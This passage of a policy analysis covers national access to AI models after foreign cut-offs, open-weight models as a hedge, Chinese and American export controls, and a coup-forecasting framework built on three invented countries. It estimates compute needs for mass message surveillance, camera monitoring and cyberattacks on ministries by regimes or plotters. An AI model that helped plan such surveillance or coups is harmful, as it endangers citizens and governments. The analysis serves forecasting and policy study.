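The damage was limited, however, because the order named two models from one company, and customers could switch to an older Claude model or to one of OpenAI's. The interruption also lasted only nineteen days. The episode is good evidence that a government can cut off hosted access quickly, but much weaker evidence of what a long interruption would do to a country. The order surprised lawyers, who had not generally regarded a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. The French president warned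 that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Downloaded models kept running, because running a copy of Qwen on one's own server requires no permission from Alibaba or Washington. According to Lawfare, an American website on law and security, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. According to the article, the timing was no coincidence. That may be true of the release dates and the advertising, but training such models takes more than a day or two, so work on them must have begun before the order.

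R Street Institute's *Model Panic* places GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. That comparison looks too generous, since CAISI found the model about six months behind in general ability. GLM-5.2 would still have been an adequate substitute for many of Fable's customers if they had machines to run it on.

### Open weights as a hedge

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries without a frontier developer, along with negotiated guarantees of access to closed models. Their main reason is that no foreign government can switch off a model once a country has the weights and a machine to run them. They consider training a frontier model out of reach for such countries. Running good models for the government and essential services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

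A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose 100,000 civil servants lose a hosted model and switch to K3. If each asks 50 questions a day and K3 writes 3,000 tokens per answer, they need 15 billion tokens a day. One B300 server generates about 48 million a day at the speed Umans measured, so the government needs about 315 servers, or 2,500 cards. Renting them at Spheron's price would cost about $149 million a year. If all the questions came during an eight-hour working day, the government would need three times as many servers.

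A country's stock of compute is therefore a fair guide to how much of its lost access it could replace. A planning staff of 20 would need one server to run a downloaded model, but only a country with thousands of suitable cards could move its whole civil service to such a model within days.

Woodward and Rogoyski call an older model "a floor, not parity". It can sort security logs, review code and identify the most urgent updates, but attackers may have a better one. They also warn that an open-weight model's origins may raise doubts and that developers may withhold later versions.

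They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison helps explain why even friendly governments look for alternatives, but it fits open-weight models less well, because Europe can build replacements for Galileo's satellites, while a country that downloads K3 has no means of making K4.

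### The dispute in Washington over Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, and the launch of K3 on 16 July 2026 alarmed some American officials. AKE (2026), a risk consultancy, reported that evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

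The technology industry objected quickly. On 22 July, the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It wanted safeguards based on what a model can do and how people use it, and opposed restrictions on publication itself. Two days later, Microsoft issued a joint statement with Nvidia, Meta and others, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories noted that open-source software already supports most of the internet, and argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders cannot inspect closed models.

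Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Little Tech Association's letter accepted stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country controls or operates remotely, but not for published weights that an American company runs itself. The distinction is sensible, although downloaded weights could still contain a weakness someone deliberately trained into them.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the joint statement as first published, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that both were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A protectionist ban would also not address Amodei's main fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States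 has. Woodward and Rogoyski's account and Amodei's could both be true if the companies asked for restrictions short of a ban.

In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees argued for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that they found American companies adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing more American open-weight models.

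*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if the United States does not lead on open-weight models, China will. American policy may already be helping China. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan expects the order against Anthropic to make much of the world prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin".

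An American ban would affect foreign users mainly by restricting distribution. It could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or offering the files for download, as Hugging Face does, but it would not apply to a server in a foreign ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, which cost more than the copies.

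### Whether Beijing might stop the releases

The Chinese government has more direct control over the supply. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) refers to talks in which the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The strictest option was a ban on publicly releasing their most advanced models. Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai that urged the audience to encourage open source but also called for monitoring and early-warning systems. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

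Beijing has strong reasons to let Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that these releases help make up for China's shortage of compute and give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. The United States also has no legal tools for regulating published weights, so Chinese developers can reach foreign users by publishing them, even if Washington objects.

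The main reason for restricting these models is that a release can't be undone. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the July talks partly to worries about the models' cyberattack capabilities, and someone could use a Chinese model to attack China. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, the state would review frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

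On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not the use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt.

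The Chinese draft almost reverses American practice. It exempts hosted access and puts at least some conditions on releasing weights, whereas the Diffusion rule exempted published weights and the June order cut off hosted access. If the ministry adopts the draft, foreigners will get Chinese AI most easily through hosted access, which China can later cut off.

Observers disagree about how much will change. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. The ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes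 Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Any model that is very good at programming can do some of both, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. Officials who interpret these categories strictly could therefore block almost every frontier release, while lenient ones might allow a release if the developer first weakened the model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

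Releases have continued so far. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft. It is less clear whether releases have been delayed. GLM-5.3 had test scores in August, and Hedlin listed it among open-weight models on 24 September, but EconoTimes reported the publication of its weights as new on 22 October. If the later date is right, downloaders waited about two months for the weights, compared with 11 days for K3. A three-month review would roughly double the lag Raschka measured for K3.1 Pro in December.

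If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the supply of open-weight models would not end, because American companies also publish them. Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro in early December, so switching to it would be a modest loss at first. The gap to the frontier could widen later if American developers have less reason to publish without Chinese competition.

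### How a frozen copy ages

A downloaded model does not get worse, but the frontier moves away from it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind in early 2026. For someone who downloads such a model and never replaces it,

points behind = 8 + 14 × years since download

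The table also gives the frontier's advantage in the length of tasks a model can complete, assuming an initial lag of four months and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Time since download | Points behind the frontier | Frontier's advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 15 | 7 times |
| 1 year | 22 | 22 times |
| 2 years | 36 | 220 times |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about eight points, so after a year the user is nearly three times that far behind. The last column is much less certain, because a doubling time measured in 2026 may not last until 2028. That column also compares the copy with the frontier, but a model that could do 12-hour tasks when the user downloaded it can still do them two years later.

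A censor could therefore keep using the same model for years without new weights. The model wouldn't recognize new slang or the names of new opposition groups, but the censor could list these in the prompt or fine-tune the model on recent posts. A hacker would be hurt more by using an old model, except when attacking a ministry that rarely installs updates. A country that can't get new weights is in a similar position to one that refuses them out of distrust, and both can still improve the old model with better software and search tools.

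### Denying the chips

Governments can also restrict the hardware. Khawam (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint. Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open-weight models to the subsidised telecom equipment that China once sold abroad, and says the weights are useless without the technology around them.

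For a small user who already has a server, a chip ban would take effect slowly. If each of the eight cards in a B300 server has a 5% chance of failing in any year, then after three years without replacements there is a 29% chance that all eight still work and a 91% chance that at least six do. Six cards have enough memory for K3's weights, though the owner would have to reconfigure the server and accept fewer simultaneous users. Smaller models could keep running after more cards failed.

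A small user without a server, such as a faction that needs only eight cards, could probably still get one. Smugglers brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The faction could also rent machines in a third country if it was willing to trust the host. A government that wants to move 100,000 civil servants to K3 would have more difficulty, because it needs at least 2,500 of the newest cards and the United States could notice and refuse a purchase that large.

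## Three invented countries scored by compute and by usable AI

No published measure of national access to AI records whether a country could keep a good model running after a foreign supplier withdrew. Some researchers have measured how many people use AI, tested what particular systems can do, or mapped which parts a government controls itself. Each approach covers something chip counts miss, and a forecaster could combine the three.

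### Counting users

Countries rank very differently by AI use than by compute. The United States leads the world in AI infrastructure and frontier models, but Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranked it 24th in use, with 28.3% of working-age people using generative AI. By the second quarter of 2026, its share had risen to 33.0% and its rank to 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, which the Oxford map put in the Compute Desert in 2023, ranked first with 73.3%, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

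Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft gets these figures. It starts with Windows users who share data about their activity, and finds the proportion who visit any of 19 listed AI services, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. It then scales this up to the whole population:

share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

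In countries where unusually few people share their data, Microsoft mixes the country's own figure with the world average. Suppose the world average is 15%, a country's own data show 5%, and its users share data at half the average rate. Microsoft would then use 10%, before adjusting for computers and phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are especially uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

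Many small or poor countries get only a regional average, which makes the measure nearly useless for studying coups. In Misra and colleagues' data, Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso and Guinea, where soldiers seized power between 2020 and 2023, all have a value of 8.71%. So does Ghana, which has had no successful coup since 1981. Where Microsoft has national data, use closely follows GDP per person (rank correlation 0.83), so the measure would add little for a forecaster who already takes income into account.

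Using a hosted chatbot also doesn't show that anyone in the country can run a model. Usage figures include people who open ChatGPT but miss those who run Qwen on a laptop. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, and attributes its popularity partly to its open weights. But these figures presumably count visits to DeepSeek's own chatbot, which the company could block at any time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual ChatGPT plans, and the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* relies on web traffic, so neither counts people who run models themselves.

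Scientific papers provide better evidence about open-weight models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 published since January 2023 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Of the 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated how the choice depends on whether the first or last author works in China:

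| Model used in 2026 | Author at a Chinese institution | No apparent link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight | 15.0% | 18.5% |

Scientists in China therefore prefer Chinese models, not open-weight models in general. The study compares China with everyone else, so it can't rank small states. Dunivin could identify the first or last author's country for just 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen. A paper that used Qwen also doesn't show where the model ran, because the researchers may have paid a company to host it. Still, researchers who have fine-tuned an open-weight model have learned a skill their country would need if it lost access to hosted models.

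### Testing systems and mapping dependence

Gupta and Reddie want governments to test what a military system can do rather than infer its danger from its compute. One of their examples is Zhousidun, a dataset from China for training software to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. A small model can learn a task like this.

Each proposed test specifies the data, scoring method, conditions of use and hardware. A cyber test, for instance, would measure how quickly a model writes working exploits, with and without access to the target's source code. Specifying the hardware is particularly useful because if a model passes on one gaming card, anyone with that card and the weights could presumably get the same result. But the result applies to a system, so someone would still have to find out which countries have that system.

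CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a framework for describing that kind of dependence. It covers why a government wants sovereign AI and which layers the country controls, from chips and data centres to models and applications. India, for example, has its own language models but relies on American cloud companies and GPUs. CSET calls such mixtures "partial sovereignty". The framework doesn't score countries or estimate how long each layer would keep working if its supplier withdrew.

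A simple count of government servers would also be misleading in a case CSET describes. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, markets packages of models and on-site hardware to foreign governments. CSET names Malaysia and Kenya among the countries that can host AI this way while still depending on Chinese technology. An on-site server gives a ministry much less independence if only the supplier's engineers can repair it or change its software.

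### Hostland, Rackland and Cardland

A better measure would record the hardware that a country's users can access, the best model that runs on it, and who could take either away. The example below applies this measure to three invented countries in December 2026, each with 10 million people and ordinary internet connections.

Hostland has two American-owned data centres with 10,000 B300 cards between them, or 1,250 servers. Its government and residents have no suitable hardware. Rackland has no cloud region, but a ministry owns a rack with two B300 servers and has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cardland's government has 20 RTX 5090 gaming cards and a copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

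| | Hostland | Rackland | Cardland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by compute | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Best model it can run | K3.1 Pro, on rented servers | K3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Tokens it can write per day | 60 billion | 95 million | 180 million |
| Lag | About 3 months | About 3 months | 6–12 months, by a 2025 estimate |
| What a foreign government could cut off immediately | Hosted models and the servers | Hosted models | Hosted models |
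| What it could cut off over time | – | New chips and new weights | New weights, and perhaps new cards |
| Best model left after an immediate cut-off | None | K3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-27B |

The figures for Hostland and Rackland assume that each server generates 552 tokens per second, the speed Umans measured for K3. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 17 gigabytes, so a gaming card can generate at most about 106 tokens per second for a single request. Cardland can generate more tokens than Rackland only because its model is much smaller. If both ran Qwen, Rackland could generate more, since its cards have 3.6 times the combined memory bandwidth of Cardland's. Reporting tokens per day without naming the model would therefore be misleading.

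In normal times, the three countries have about the same access to the best closed models despite their different hardware, because anyone with an internet connection and a bank card can usually subscribe. Hostland gains little from having the data centres nearby, apart from faster responses and the option of keeping data in the country.

### Which ranks change

Hostland still ranks first in training. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. If one B300 does the work of three H800s, Hostland's data centres could repeat it in about four days, given the owner's permission and enough skilled engineers. Rackland's 16 cards would need almost seven years. Gaming cards in separate offices would be even less suitable.

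Hostland also stays first in volume. At the earlier estimate of 150,000 tokens per clerk per day, it could do the work of about 400,000 clerks, compared with about 640 for Rackland and 1,200 for Cardland if Cardland's smaller model were good enough.

After a cut-off, the order becomes Rackland, Cardland and then Hostland. Soldiers could occupy Hostland's data centres, but running them without the owner's passwords, software and technicians would be difficult. Local engineers might succeed after some months, which would be too late for a three-day coup.

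An average would hide this reversal. If Hostland lost access on 1% of days, it could still average over 59 billion tokens a day, hundreds of times as many as Rackland. But foreign governments are most likely to cut off access during a crisis, when a new regime might need it most. Publishing the normal and cut-off figures separately would be better than combining them in one index.

The new ranking is also easy to overturn. Hostland's government could buy 20 gaming cards for under $50,000, buy computers to put them in, and download Qwen before any crisis. Hostland would then be level with Cardland, and no national count would show the change.

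### Comparing the countries on four tasks

The table uses the earlier estimates of what surveillance and cyberattacks require. Reading messages and describing camera footage are fixed-threshold tasks, while cyberattacks are adversarial.

| Task | Hostland | Rackland | Cardland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the messages of 10 million people | Yes, if the owner allows it | Yes | Probably, with a small model |
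| Describe footage from 3 million cameras | Yes, if the owner allows it | No | No |
| Attack a poorly defended ministry from inside | Probably, if the owner allows it | Probably | Unknown |
| Attack a well-defended frontier power | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

Compute rank makes almost no difference for the messages. Rackland could process them all with a small model on one server and use K3.1 Pro on the other to examine suspicious ones. Cardland's 20 cards would be enough if each could process about 8,700 tokens per second, which may require a model smaller than Qwen3.8-27B. The ranking by compute is right for the cameras, because that task needs more than 2,000 data-centre cards.

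Hostland's much greater compute would help it less in a cyberattack than one might expect. Its attackers would probably avoid closed models, which might refuse or expose them. Like Rackland's attackers, they would probably use K3.1 Pro, but they would run it on a foreign company's servers. K3.1 Pro's five-month lag in AISI's tests would matter mainly against the frontier power. Cardland's chances are hard to judge because the published cyber tests mostly cover models too large for a gaming card.

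A secret faction in Hostland couldn't safely use the data centres. It would have to buy its own gaming cards or server, just like a faction in Cardland. We could learn almost nothing about either faction's access to AI from a national total.

### Why the measure would be hard to produce

Researchers would have trouble finding a rack like Rackland's in a real country. Rackland's rack is in the ministry's basement and draws only about 28 kilowatts, so it needs no special building that a satellite could photograph. Customs records might include the 16 cards, but an error of only 5% in an estimate of 10,000 cards is 500 cards, enough for 31 such racks. Public tenders would help only where governments publish them.

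Downloads are no easier to trace. Someone can download a file once and copy it to a thousand machines, or download it ten times and never run it. People can also carry the weights across a border on a disk. So even a complete record of downloads from Hugging Face would not show which countries have a working copy.

Skill may be the largest gap. Epoch AI points out that a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, such as tools for searching the web or running code. OpenAI's o3 did substantially better when it had tools, with the same training compute. Two ministries with identical servers could get very different results because one has better programmers. Papers like those Dunivin collected can show that a country has some skilled people, but a lack of papers is only weak evidence that it has none, especially among soldiers and police.

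A practical exercise would be more informative. Following Gupta and Reddie's approach, an evaluator could give a government team a server, disconnect it from the internet and see how much of a fixed set of tasks the team completes in a week. This would work only with groups that agree to be tested, which might include a friendly government but not a faction planning a coup.

### Using compute in a coup forecast

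Once every country can download the same weights, their availability can't explain why one country has a coup and another doesn't, but it could still make coups more likely everywhere. Suppose three countries have annual coup risks of 0.5%, 2% and 5%, and open-weight models raise the odds of a coup by half in each. The risks become about 0.75%, 3% and 7.3%. A forecaster who ignored the models would still rank the countries correctly but would underestimate the number of coups.

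That general increase would be hard to detect. With 100 countries of each kind, the expected number of coups in a year would rise from 7.5 to 11. Even if the models had no effect, there would be a 14% chance of 11 or more coups in a given year. Comparing many years before and after the models appeared would help, but wars, economic crises and other technologies would also have changed.

The same model may also have different effects in different places. A simple equation allows for this:

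log odds of a coup = *a* + *bA* + *cX* + *dAX*

Here *A* is the availability of capable open-weight models, and *X* is something that varies between countries, such as whether the plotters control the telephone company. If *A* is the same everywhere, *bA* is too. But the effect of *X* is *c* + *dA*, so controlling the telephone company may matter more as models improve. For example, two countries might both start with a 2% risk, with plotters controlling the telephone company in only one of them. If open-weight models double the odds only in that country, its risk rises to 3.9% while the other's stays at 2%.

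Forecasters should therefore look for differences that affect what plotters can do with a model. These include whether plotters can collect officials' messages, whether any of them already have access to the ministry's network, how many soldiers and clerks would have to cooperate, and whether software could do those people's jobs. It also matters whether the government can call on foreign defenders.

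The same model is also more useful in some languages than in others. Microsoft attributes part of South Korea's rise in AI use, from 25.9% to 30.7% in the second half of 2025, to models becoming much better at Korean. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Japan. Plotters whose officials write in a language that models handle poorly would get less help from the same download.

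Forecasters should still count national compute when a plan needs a lot of it. Watching every camera or replacing a whole civil service takes hundreds or thousands of cards, so they can rule out a country without them for now, unless it can rent them. For a plan that needs one server, a lack of national compute should not rule out any country, and doubling a large national stock should barely change the estimate. Forecasters should instead ask whether the plotters themselves could get a server or a few gaming cards, which they probably could in most countries.

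A large stock of compute matters most in the few countries that can build frontier models. Forecasters should separately estimate the danger that one of these countries will keep its best model to itself, because a rival's copy of K3.1 Pro would be a weak defence against a much better secret system.
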